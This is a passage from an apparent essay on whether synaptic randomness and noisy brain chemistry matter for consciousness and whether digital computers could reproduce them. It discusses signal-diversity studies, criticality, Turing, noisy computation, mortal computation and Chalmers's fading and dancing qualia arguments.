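Other measures use the brain's spontaneous activity, without a pulse or averaging over repeated trials. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, analysed recordings of the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They turned each signal into a string of digits, with 1 where the signal was stronger than its average and 0 where it was weaker. A compression algorithm then split the string into pieces, each different from the ones before it, and more pieces meant a more diverse signal. For example, the algorithm splits 0000000000 into four pieces (0, 00, 000, 0000) and 0100011011 into six (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11).

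This kind of diversity falls in deep sleep and under propofol. Schartner and colleagues found that it rises above its normal waking level on psychedelics. On their most consistent measure, scores were higher than on a placebo in 12 of 14 people on psilocybin, all 19 on a low dose of ketamine, and 14 of 15 on LSD. The two exceptions on psilocybin had reported the least intense experiences. The psilocybin result was not statistically significant for the group as a whole. Changes in the strength of brain rhythms explained only part of the increase.

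The results fit the entropic brain hypothesis, which Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues proposed in 2014. Entropy here measures how unpredictable brain activity is. According to the hypothesis, experience becomes richer as entropy increases, within limits, and too much or too little entropy may end consciousness.

But a diversity score can't distinguish rich activity from noise. Schartner and colleagues point out that a random string gets the highest score, yet nobody thinks television static is more conscious than a film. The score also can't distinguish chance from complicated rules. The binary digits of pi would score about as high as a long series of coin tosses, although a fixed rule determines every digit. A brain's activity could likewise be diverse because of chance events at its synapses, or because many neurons interact in complicated ways.

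Two studies have measured both spontaneous diversity and PCI in people on psychedelics. In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, a low dose of ketamine raised diversity but had no significant effect on PCI. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports the same pattern for psilocybin. One possible explanation is that brain areas become more independent on these drugs. That would make spontaneous signals more varied, but it wouldn't make the response to a pulse more complex, because that also depends on areas affecting one another.

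The ketamine researchers also found that spontaneous diversity differed between people with their eyes open and people with their eyes closed. Opening or closing the eyes makes no difference to PCI. Since people are fully conscious either way, spontaneous diversity must partly reflect something other than whether they are conscious.

### Seeing something steadies the brain

Most of the evidence suggests that brain activity is less variable when someone sees an image than when they miss it, which counts against the idea that consciousness simply goes with more variable activity. In *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived* (2015), Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed people images so faint that they saw them only some of the time. When people reported seeing the image, the pattern of brain activity varied less from trial to trial. It also changed less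 from moment to moment within each trial, and the researchers could classify trials as seen or unseen from this stability alone. In patients with brain injuries who listened to sounds, the same measure of stability varied with the level of consciousness that doctors had diagnosed.

Another 2015 study, by Moti Salti and colleagues, seemed to contradict part of this. They used brain activity to work out where an image had appeared. A method that worked at one moment carried over less well to later moments when people had seen the image than when they hadn't, so the pattern of activity seemed to change more in seen trials. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* suggests that the two teams got different results because they measured stability differently. Its experiment confirmed that activity varies less between trials when people see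 the image.

Brain activity can change from moment to moment and still follow the same course each time a stimulus is shown. The results on psychedelics don't conflict with this either, because Schartner and colleagues measured how varied brain activity was over two seconds of rest, when many thoughts and sensations may come and go. A brain could have a wide range of patterns available and still settle reliably into one of them when a particular image appears.

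Variability may still help determine whether someone sees a faint image. People see the same image on some trials and miss it on others, so something in the brain must differ between those trials. The difference could be noise or a slower change in attention or alertness.

### What makes an ambiguous picture switch?

Noise may also affect when experience changes. In binocular rivalry, perception switches between the two pictures at irregular intervals. In most models, two groups of neurons compete, and the dominant group's response gradually weakens (adaptation), which lets the other group take over.

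Adaptation alone would make the pictures alternate at regular intervals. With noise alone, the intervals would vary, but too many would be short. For example, if noise gave each picture a 20% chance of ending in any given second, a picture would last five seconds on average, but the most common duration would be one second. In real rivalry, such short periods are less common than medium ones.

In *Noise-induced alternations in attractor models of perceptual bistability*, Rubén Moreno-Bote describes a model that he and his colleagues published in 2007, in which noise makes perception switch between two pictures. Without noise, one picture stays in view for good. But the timing of the switches is realistic only when noise and adaptation are precisely balanced. In *A Common Neurodynamical Mechanism Could Mediate Externally Induced and Intrinsically Generated Transitions*, Panagiotaropoulos,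 Kapoor and colleagues (2013) used recordings from the prefrontal cortex to narrow down the settings of a similar model. They concluded that noise drives the switches in rivalry, but that the brain is close to the point where adaptation would drive them by itself.

The timing of the switches doesn't show where the noise comes from. *Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making* describes a quite different model that reproduces much of the same irregular timing using many small groups of neurons that flip between two states. In *Levelt's laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete*, researchers list chance variation in vesicle release among the suggested sources of noise, along with irregular firing and changes in overall transmitter levels. They think noise matters more for faint pictures and adaptation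 more for high-contrast ones.

Even if vesicles cause the switches, this would show only that chemical noise helps determine which picture someone sees at a given moment. When Moreno-Bote's model runs without noise, it stays on one picture. A person whose brain did the same would presumably keep seeing that picture, as people do with ordinary pictures that never switch.

### On the edge of chaos

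Some researchers think the conscious brain stays near a critical point, a boundary between order and disorder. Suppose each impulse leads to m further impulses on average, after allowing for inhibition. If m is 0.9, a cascade started by one impulse has an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 impulses before it dies out. If m is 0.99, the average is 100. If m is greater than 1, activity can grow until something stops it. At the critical point, where m is exactly 1, cascades come in all sizes, so a small event can affect almost any part of the network.

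Daniel Toker and colleagues (2022) studied a different boundary, the one between stability and chaos. Small differences fade in a stable system but grow in a chaotic one, such as the weather, until prediction becomes impossible. The team found that slow electrical activity in the cortex was close to this boundary in waking people and monkeys. It moved away during anaesthesia and generalised seizures, and psychedelics seemed to bring it closer. In *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, Toker and colleagues (2024) extended this work to the thalamus and found that the cortex and thalamus exchanged more information when their activity was nearer the boundary.

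Criticality may not be special to consciousness. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* (2020) notes that researchers have found signs of it in leeches and in rat neurons grown in a dish. In that paper's experiment on one macaque, propofol made cascades of activity much smaller and shorter, while ketamine left them more like those of the waking brain. Some signs of criticality remained under both anaesthetics. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe have also shown that systems with no critical point can produce the same spread of cascade sizes when they receive noisy input.

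Recent evidence hasn't settled the question. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a review from July 2026, says that nobody has tested criticality directly in thalamic recordings from patients with these disorders. The closest evidence is a 2025 study in which patients were more likely to recover if one of their thalamic rhythms was neither very stable nor very irregular. *From structure to experience*, from October 2026, notes that few studies have looked at criticality and psychedelics, and that entropy is only one feature of a critical system.

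Even if Toker and colleagues are right, a conscious brain need not contain any randomness. A system that is chaotic in the mathematical sense can follow exact rules, with no element of chance. A brain near a critical point would be equally sensitive to small events whether or not they were due to chance.

### Could the variation come from synapses?

The signals in these studies come from very large numbers of neurons, so they can't show the randomness of single synapses directly. The made-up synapse with five release sites varied by 68% of its average from one impulse to the next. If a million such synapses vary independently, their total varies by only about 0.07%. The diversity Schartner and colleagues measured must therefore come mostly from activity that many neurons share. A few vesicles might start some of that activity, since the cortex amplifies small differences, but the connections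 between neurons would determine how it spreads.

The drug studies don't suggest a role for random transmitter release either. LSD and psilocybin act mainly on a different receptor from ketamine, yet all three raise the diversity of activity in similar parts of the brain. This suggests that diversity depends on what the network is doing and that different chemical changes can produce it. None of these studies measured whether the drugs made transmitter release more random.

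There is good evidence that conscious brains have organised, varied activity, but only weak evidence that the variation has to be random. A direct test would have to change the randomness of release without changing its average strength, which ordinary drugs can't easily do. If a drug raised the release probability at the made-up synapse from 0.3 to 0.9, the relative variation in release would fall from 68% to 15%, but the average would triple, from 1.5 packets to 4.5. To cancel out that increase, an experimenter would have to cut the effect of each packet to a third at synapses throughout the brain, and then find out whether the person was still conscious.

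## Can a digital computer reproduce a noisy chemical process?

Randomness is hard to remove from a living brain, but a programmer can set it to any level in a simulated one. Some critics of computational functionalism doubt that simulated randomness is good enough, arguing that random and continuous processes do things no digital computer can do exactly. If consciousness depended on one of those things, running a program would never be enough to produce it.

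### Turing and the continuous brain

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The paper also answered an early version of this objection, which held that a digital computer can't imitate a nervous system because the computer jumps between separate states while the nervous system varies continuously. A small error about the size of one nerve impulse could become a large error about what the next neuron does.

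Turing agreed that the nervous system isn't a machine with separate states. In reply, he considered a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations by turning shafts and wheels. No digital computer can predict exactly what it will print when asked for the value of pi. But a digital computer can pick 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 at random, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

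To reproduce a noisy chemical process, a digital computer needs a source of chance. Turing described computers with a "random element", which can follow instructions such as throwing a die and storing the result. The man in the Chinese Room did the same when he rolled a die to simulate the release of neurotransmitter.

Turing's reply concerns what an interrogator could notice, so it doesn't settle whether the machine would have any experiences. It also leaves open the mathematical question of whether a machine that makes random choices can solve problems that no ordinary computer can. If so, a brain whose synapses behave randomly might be able to as well.

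### Can dice solve more problems?

No ordinary computer can solve some problems. For example, it follows from Turing's work in 1936 that no computer can list all the programs that run for ever. A computer can, however, list all the programs that eventually stop, by running them all a little at a time and writing down each one when it stops.

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved that if a machine that throws dice can produce exactly the right list more than half the time, an ordinary machine can produce that list too. The ordinary machine works through every possible sequence of throws, starting with the shortest. For each item, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that would make the random machine print that item, and it writes the item down once the total passes one half. The total eventually passes one half for every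 item that belongs on the list and for no others.

Working through every possible sequence of random outcomes can be very slow, since even 20 coin tosses have more than a million. Randomness might therefore still save a machine time.

The proof also needs the probabilities to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate them to any number of digits. A probability of 0.3 is computable. If a coin's bias were an uncomputable number, a machine could estimate its digits by flipping the coin and counting heads, and so get information that no program could supply.

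A brain could hardly use this. Measuring a release probability near 0.3 to within about 0.001 requires counting releases over roughly 210,000 impulses. Measuring it to within a millionth would take 210 billion impulses, or about 670 years at ten impulses a second, and the synapse's chemistry would have changed long before then.

### Noise makes continuous machines weaker

Continuous quantities look like a better source of extra computing power. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a neural network with infinitely precise connection strengths could compute things that no Turing machine can. An exact number can have infinitely many digits, so the strength of a single connection could store the answers to infinitely many questions.

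Noise makes nearly all those digits useless. If a neuron's voltage can vary over 100 millivolts, but noise blurs it by about 0.1 millivolts, other neurons can distinguish only about 1,000 levels, which a computer can represent with about ten binary digits.

In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a general version of this for a class of models that includes networks of neurons that fire impulses. Even the slightest analogue noise reduces such a network to the power of a finite automaton. A finite automaton, such as a turnstile, has a fixed number of states and no extra storage, so it can do less than a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage.

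Some kinds of noise make the network even weaker. Maass and Sontag considered noise that follows a bell curve. This noise has no upper limit, so at every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to wipe out whatever the network has stored. They proved that such a network can't even reliably tell whether a string of 0s and 1s began with a 0. If the chance of losing the first digit were 1% at each step, the network would still have it only 37% of the time after 100 steps, and less than 1% of the time after 500.

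These proofs undermine the argument that brains can outdo digital computers because brain chemistry is continuous. That argument depends on infinite precision, which the noise in the chemistry removes. The proofs don't show that brains are less powerful than laptops, because they concern inputs of unlimited length, and a real laptop also has finite memory and some chance of error.

### What "only in distribution" means

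Seth says that Turing computation excludes chaos and functions with continuous variables or random elements. Digital computers routinely simulate such processes, but he points out that they match a random process only in its distribution, not in any specific instance, and that the match is generally not exact. Brains might therefore do things that are not Turing computations, and consciousness might depend on them. His candidates include electromagnetic fields, exact timing and transmitters that diffuse freely.

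Two random processes are equal in distribution if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if individual runs differ. A computer with a source of fair coin tosses can match a release probability of 0.3 exactly. Four tosses have 16 equally likely results, which the program numbers from 0 to 15. If the number is 10 or more, the program repeats all four tosses. If it is 0, 1 or 2, the program simulates a release.

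A simulated synapse won't release transmitter on the same impulses as the real one, but the real synapse wouldn't repeat its own pattern either if given the same impulses again. If the release probability is 0.3, two independent runs match on a given impulse with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and on 20 impulses in a row with probability 0.58²⁰, or about 2 in 100,000.

A synapse doesn't repeat its own exact sequence of chance events, so a computer's inability to repeat a particular run doesn't show that it fails to do what a synapse does. A similar reply applies to the objection that a brain's experience depends on its exact sequence of chance events, which a simulation wouldn't share. Other conscious brains don't share that sequence, and the same brain doesn't repeat it an hour later.

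A simulation has to match more than each synapse's average release rate. Suppose a modulator keeps the release probability of two synapses at 0.1 half the time and at 0.5 the other half. Each synapse releases on 30% of impulses overall, and both release together on 13%. A program that treated them as independent, each with a fixed probability of 0.3, would make them release together on only 9%. A good simulation has to reproduce such correlations across the whole brain, for any input the brain might receive. That would be extremely difficult, but it is possible in principle as long as the probabilities are computable.

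Seth's point about exactness is more serious for continuous quantities, because a digital computer has to round them off.

### Rounding errors and the weather

Turing remarked that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In such a chaotic system, rounding errors grow too. Computers commonly store numbers to about 16 digits. If errors in a simulated brain doubled every 10 milliseconds (a made-up rate), an error in the last digit would grow as large as the number itself in about half a second. After that, the simulation and the original would no longer agree in detail.

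Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, accept for the sake of argument that brains and computers differ in this way, but deny that the difference must matter for consciousness. Over time, a chaotic system settles into a limited set of states called an attractor. Weather models soon get the details wrong, but they still capture how hurricanes form, their size and speed, and their calm eye. A simulated brain might likewise diverge from the real one in detail and still have whatever features matter for consciousness.

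Klatzmann and Doerig think that anyone who disagrees should explain why chaos matters to consciousness when hurricanes can form in a model without exact continuity. One possible test is whether people are conscious when their brain activity is in one part of its attractor and unconscious when it is in another. Toker and colleagues found roughly this kind of result when they measured how far brain activity is from chaos. But that distance is a statistical property, which a digital simulation could share without following the same path as the brain.

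The comparison with weather works only if rounding preserves the long-run behaviour, and sometimes it doesn't. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. In binary, doubling shifts the digits one place to the left. If a computer keeps four digits and starts from 0.1011, it gets 0.0110, 0.1100, 0.1000 and then 0.0000, where it stays. With exact numbers, the value would wander between 0 and 1 forever from nearly every starting point.

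Adding noise solves this problem. If the computer puts a random digit at the right-hand end after each shift, the digits never run out, and the numbers change much as the exact numbers would. A noisy chaotic system can therefore be easier to imitate than a noiseless one.

Noise is present throughout the brain, and the release of one vesicle more or less is a far larger disturbance than a rounding error in the sixteenth digit. Because the cortex amplifies small disturbances, chemical noise would make two perfect copies of a living brain diverge, probably well before a rounding error of that size had any effect.

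### Do the random numbers have to be random?

Most programs use a pseudo-random generator instead of real chance. It follows a fixed rule to produce numbers that look random. A simple version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15, and after 16 steps it is back at 7. The starting number is called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series.

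Language models usually choose their words this way. For each word (or part of a word), the model calculates a probability for every possible continuation. It might give "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks "mat" if the number is below 0.6, "sofa" if between 0.6 and 0.9, and "roof" if higher. If the seed, the question and everything else in the calculation stay the same, the model writes the same answer word for word.

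Engineers could instead draw the numbers from a component that measures heat-driven fluctuations in a circuit. The answers would have the same distribution, so nobody could tell the difference by reading them. Turing noted that observers can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since a machine that used the digits of pi could behave similarly.

If consciousness needs real chance, then replacing a conscious machine's physical source of random numbers with a pseudorandom generator could make it unconscious, even though nothing else about how it works had changed. No one has evidence for this. Even if it were true, it would hardly be an obstacle to conscious machines, because a physical source of randomness is easy to add to a computer.

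A bad generator can create links between parts of a simulation that don't exist in the brain, though. The toy generator alternates between odd and even numbers, so if two simulated synapses took turns using it, one would always get odd numbers and the other even. Better generators don't have such obvious patterns, and nobody knows a practical way to tell the output of a cryptographic generator from truly random numbers without the seed.

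Language models and brains differ more in where randomness enters the calculation than in the quality of that randomness. In a language model, chance comes in after the model has calculated the odds for each word, while in the brain, chance events occur at synapses throughout the calculation. A programmer could also put random numbers inside an artificial network. If that turned out to matter for consciousness, a computational functionalist would say that the randomness was part of the right computation.

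### A mind that loads the dice

All this assumes that the odds of transmitter release at a synapse depend only on its physical state. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that the mind can change those odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* calls their proposal probably the most concrete suggestion of how present-day quantum mechanics could play a role in brain processes.

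Beck and Eccles proposed that quantum tunnelling triggers transmitter release. In tunnelling, a particle passes through a barrier that it doesn't have the energy to climb over. The particle in their model is a quasi-particle, a collective motion of many particles that behaves like a single one. The model gives release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with measurements. In standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines whether the particle gets through on a given occasion. Eccles thought this allowed the mind to influence the brain, and suggested that an intention briefly raises the probability of release.

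If Eccles was right that intentions change the probability that a synapse releases transmitter, random numbers with fixed odds would not reproduce a brain. But a change in the odds is a physical effect that researchers could in principle measure. With a release probability of 0.3, a synapse releases transmitter on about 3,000 of 10,000 impulses, with a standard deviation of about 46. If an intention raised the probability to 0.32, the average would be 3,200, more than four standard deviations higher.

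According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beck and Eccles gave no further justification for the idea that intentions affect neurotransmitter release. The idea also has a problem of scale, because mental activity goes with the organised activity of many neurons, and unrelated random events at single synapses would more plausibly just make the network noisy. Beck later suggested that a quantum version of stochastic resonance could produce this organisation, but according to the encyclopedia the problem remains unsolved.

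*Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014) argues that the quantum uncertainty Eccles relied on is too small to affect a synapse, and that amplification by chaos doesn't rescue his idea. The much larger noise from heat would swamp any effect it did have. The paper allows that other quantum effects could be larger, but concludes that nobody has shown them to matter in the brain. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed one such effect, in which linked nuclear spins in calcium phosphate molecules coordinate glutamate release across many neurons. Researchers can test this proposal because different lithium isotopes should disturb the spins differently, and there is some evidence of such differences in animals.

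Ordinary quantum effects would not put the brain beyond a digital computer, which can calculate the probabilities that quantum mechanics gives, although this often takes an impractically long time. Penrose thinks that conscious acts can't be computed at all. Chance alone would not explain this, so he looks to a future theory of quantum gravity.

### What it takes to imitate one neuron

A simulation that is possible in principle may still be impractical to build. In classifying objections to digital consciousness, Campero and colleagues separate those that imply it is impossible from those that imply only that it faces serious practical obstacles.

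Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, estimated how much computation it takes to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. They sent varied input to its many synapses and recorded its output to the nearest millisecond, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the output from the input. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. A network with more layers can usually capture more complicated relationships.

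Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to imitate a model cortical neuron. The published version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* gives a range of five to eight layers. But when they removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough. NMDA receptors let little current through unless glutamate binds to them and the neuron's voltage is already raised. Several nearby inputs together can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which makes the neuron harder to imitate.

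Most of the difficulty therefore came from one type of receptor. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) calls it surprising that a single hidden layer was enough to model a neuron with all its branches and many voltage-dependent currents, as long as the neuron had only the simpler, faster glutamate receptors. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) needed only one hidden unit for the crudest kind of model neuron, which just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

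The result partly supports both sides. The chemistry of one receptor makes a large difference to what a neuron computes, so a model that treats neurons as simple switches leaves out a lot. Yet an artificial network with no chemistry learned to do nearly the same computation. The network was imitating a digital simulation, though, so it could not have learned anything the simulation left out, such as the effects of hormones over several hours.

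Adding random release would take relatively little computation. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each receives one impulse a second, the simulation needs 100 trillion random numbers a second. A single modern AI chip can do about ten times that many arithmetic operations per second. Simulating the neurons themselves, with a network of five to eight layers for each, would take far more computation.

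### Programs that die with their hardware

Computational functionalists don't have to believe that digital machines can be conscious. Campero and colleagues point out that someone may hold that consciousness is a computation that has to be analogue. Seth reaches a similar position through the idea of mortal computation, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022 and Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston developed in 2023.

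An ordinary program is "immortal" in the sense that it outlives any particular computer. It gives the same result on every machine because chips continually correct small errors that could otherwise flip a 1 or a 0. This correction uses energy, which Hinton suggested saving by using cheap analogue hardware and letting each machine learn to work with its own quirks. Suppose two chips both have a connection set to 0.5, but one multiplies the signal by 0.45 and the other by 0.56. Training on the first chip adjusts everything else to suit 0.45. The same settings may work badly on the second chip, so what the first chip learned is lost when that chip breaks.

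Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits turned out to depend on where their parts lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others on room temperature. Thompson tried to overcome the temperature dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

Seth argues that brains use too little energy to perform immortal computation. If they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, and so inseparable from the living material that carries them out. He finds this argument provocative because it starts from a computational view of the mind but still counts against conscious AI.

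But even if a brain's settings work only in that brain, different settings in another brain can achieve the same thing. One person's synapse strengths couldn't be expected to work if copied into another person's brain, yet both people can learn the same language. The lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated had very different settings but produced much the same rhythm. Hinton himself proposed passing knowledge from one mortal machine to another by training the second to give the same answers as the first. Whether two such machines could also have the same experience depends on whether experience is determined by the settings themselves or by what they achieve, and the energy argument doesn't settle that.

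Brains also correct some errors. A nerve impulse is nearly all-or-nothing, so small disturbances don't build up as it travels along a fibre. The energy argument shows at most that brains correct errors less thoroughly than chips do.

A digital computer could also simulate a mortal machine if someone measured its quirks, including the 0.45. Seth replies that nobody could guarantee an exact match, but a noisy machine, like the synapse, can't repeat its own behavior exactly either. He also argues that the simulation may not really carry out the same computation as the original, which is a version of Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and duplicating it.

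Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't favour brain chemistry over other analogue materials. It also depends mainly on lasting differences between individual machines. A mortal computer with fixed quirks would still be mortal without any randomness.

### Chips that correct every deviation

Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig (2023) used error correction to argue that if consciousness affects how a system's states change over time, AI systems can't be conscious. In outline, their argument is:

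1. Consciousness makes a difference to what happens next in a conscious system.
2. Engineers design and test computer chips so that nothing happens in them except what the design specifies. The chips prevent or suppress any deviation.
3. A chip would therefore suppress any difference that consciousness could make, so an AI system that runs on chips isn't conscious.

Computational functionalists think that consciousness makes a difference by being part of the computation. A sorting program makes a difference to the order of names on a list in the same way, although every transistor behaves exactly as its designers intended. Kleiner and Ludwig's argument requires consciousness to do something that the computational description leaves out, and a computational functionalist has no reason to accept that it does.

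Chips with a hardware source of random numbers are a possible exception to the second step, because their design specifies only the odds of each number. If consciousness acted by influencing chance events, as Eccles imagined, it could do so in these chips without violating their design. Engineers test such components for bias, but they might miss a small or occasional influence.

Brains also suppress deviations. *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* points out that cells and neural circuits have powerful ways of resisting noise. A neuron that fires when at least 15 of its 100 release sites are active will fire whether 29 or 31 are active. Kleiner and Ludwig could correctly answer that brains suppress deviations only partly, since the cortex amplifies some of them. But then consciousness would have to act through the fluctuations that remain, and London and colleagues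 calculated that the ones they studied carry no information.

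## Would experience survive if synapses were replaced one by one?

Nobody can compare the experience of a simulated brain, if it has any, with that of the brain it copies. Philosophers have therefore imagined gradually replacing parts of a conscious person's brain with artificial ones.

### A demon at the synapse

The philosopher John Haugeland proposed one such case in 1980, in a commentary on the Chinese Room article. As Searle retells it in his published reply, a thin coating stops a Chinese speaker's neurons from firing, but a demon stimulates the neurons as if they had fired. Haugeland concluded that the speaker would understand Chinese even though her neurons lacked the right causal powers and the demon, the only one who had them, understood only English.

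Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett added neurotransmitters to the story when they reprinted Searle's article in *The Mind's I* (1981). In their version, the woman's neurons can no longer send transmitter. Whenever a neuron is about to release some, a tiny and extremely fast demon "tickles" the next neuron at the right synapse. That neuron responds just as it would to real transmitter, so her brain carries on as if it were healthy.

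Searle agreed that the woman would understand Chinese. He objected only to the claim that her neurons lacked the right causal powers, because he thought they still had them and just needed help. He said that if someone had to massage his head every morning to wake him up, it wouldn't follow that his brain couldn't produce consciousness. He added that anything that reproduces the causes at a low enough level, instead of merely describing them, will reproduce the effects.

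If that answer also covers the version with transmitters, Searle has conceded a major point, that what matters about released transmitter is its effect on the next neuron. This woman understands even though no glutamate crosses any gap in her brain. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a related case, in which long fibre-optic circuits connect neurons that are far apart. When one neuron expels transmitter, only a command travels to the other end, where a mechanism releases the same molecules from its own store, so the receiving neuron still gets real transmitter.

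Hofstadter and Dennett thought Searle was inconsistent. In the Chinese Room he trusts the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but here he ignores the demon and listens to the woman. They suggested enlarging her brain to the size of the Earth and slowing the demon down to human speed, so that he resembles the man in the room. Searle could answer that living neurons still carry out most of the enlarged brain's activity, whereas the only neurons in the room are the man's. But he would have to say how much of that activity something else could take over before the woman stopped understanding.

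### Chips in place of neurons

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised that problem in the same issue of the journal. He imagined chips replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each programmed to turn inputs into outputs as the original cell did. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn argued, the person would probably go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. The words other people heard would be, to the speaker, only noises that the circuits produced.

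Pylyshyn found this astonishing. He challenged Searle to say which level of the brain matters, whether cells, protein molecules or atoms, because someone could then simulate that level using the "wrong" material. Searle's general answer to such challenges was that a simulation describes causes without reproducing them. But Pylyshyn's chips pass real signals to real neurons, unlike a description of a brain running on a separate computer.

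In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle again considered replacing neurons with chips and imagined several possible results. In one, the patient gradually goes blind. Doctors hold up a red object and the patient wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees it. In another, the patient slowly becomes paralysed.

### Fading qualia

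In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses gradual replacement to argue about experience instead of meaning. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. He defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same kind of experience.

A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which current states and inputs determine what happens next, but not what the parts are made of. The description is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers expects that describing a brain at the level of neurons would be detailed enough.

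His first argument supposes that the principle is false and draws out the consequences:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of a conscious person could have the same functional organisation but no experience.
2. Between the person and the copy there is a series of possible cases, each with slightly more silicon than the last and all with the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades away.
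4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience. That is very implausible.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences. That is also very implausible.
6. So a silicon copy with the same functional organisation probably does have experience.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, though he can still tell every shade of red apart. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, and they don't go on believing that they are wide awake.

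Some people with brain damage insist they can see when they are blind. Chalmers replies that, unlike Joe, these people have impaired reasoning. He also rejects Searle's story about the patient who knows he is going blind but can't say so. The patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't think the chips have beliefs, so nothing in his head could be the new belief that he is going blind.

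Chalmers extends the argument to the Chinese Room. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single person does everything. Chalmers concludes that if the marks on paper still have the brain's causal organisation, the system has experiences that the person doing the work doesn't share. His conclusion is close to the virtual mind reply.

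If the argument works, the silicon copy has some experience, but not necessarily the same kind as the original person. The copy might see blue where the person sees red. People in the middle of the series could see colours in between, without being badly wrong about how many shades they saw or how vivid those shades were.

### Dancing qualia

The second argument is meant to rule this out:

1. Suppose the silicon copy sees blue where the person sees red.
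2. Divide the series into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference.
3. Take the person just before that step and install the next silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch between it and the neurons it copies.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the person's experience change each time, say from red to blue and back.
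5. The functional organisation stays the same, so the person doesn't notice, even when paying full attention.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change, so the copy probably sees red too.

This argument covers absent experience as well as altered experience, because an experience could also alternate between vivid and faint. Chalmers admits some loopholes. The argument can't rule out differences too small to notice, or changes in things the person isn't attending to. It also can't directly compare systems that run at very different speeds, because a circuit from one wouldn't work properly in the other. Each step also has to be fairly small, because a flip that replaced half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one.

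Chalmers argues that fading or dancing qualia are very unlikely under our laws of nature, not that they are contradictory.

He also points out that molecules in the brain constantly move and change without affecting how it functions. If experience depended on such details, ordinary chemical changes might already be altering everyone's qualia without anyone noticing. A biological naturalist could reply that experience depends on having the right general kind of chemistry, or on being alive, neither of which changes from moment to moment. This reply is reasonable, but it gives chemical variation no role in experience unless the variation also affects how the brain functions.

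### What "the same" means for a noisy synapse

Chalmers describes a replaced brain as doing just what the original would have done. For a noisy synapse, the rules in the functional organisation have to give probabilities, and an artificial synapse needs only to match the real one's probabilities. Joe, the person with the replaced brain in Chalmers's thought experiment, would then be as likely to make any given remark as the original person, though he might say something different on a given evening.

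*Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) attributes a related point to Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Because of noise, the result of any operation in the brain varies within a band, so an artificial duplicate does as well as the original if its result falls within the same band. But staying within the band is not quite enough. The made-up synapse with five release sites can release anything from zero to five packets. A replacement that always released one would stay within that range, but it would have a lower average and no variation.

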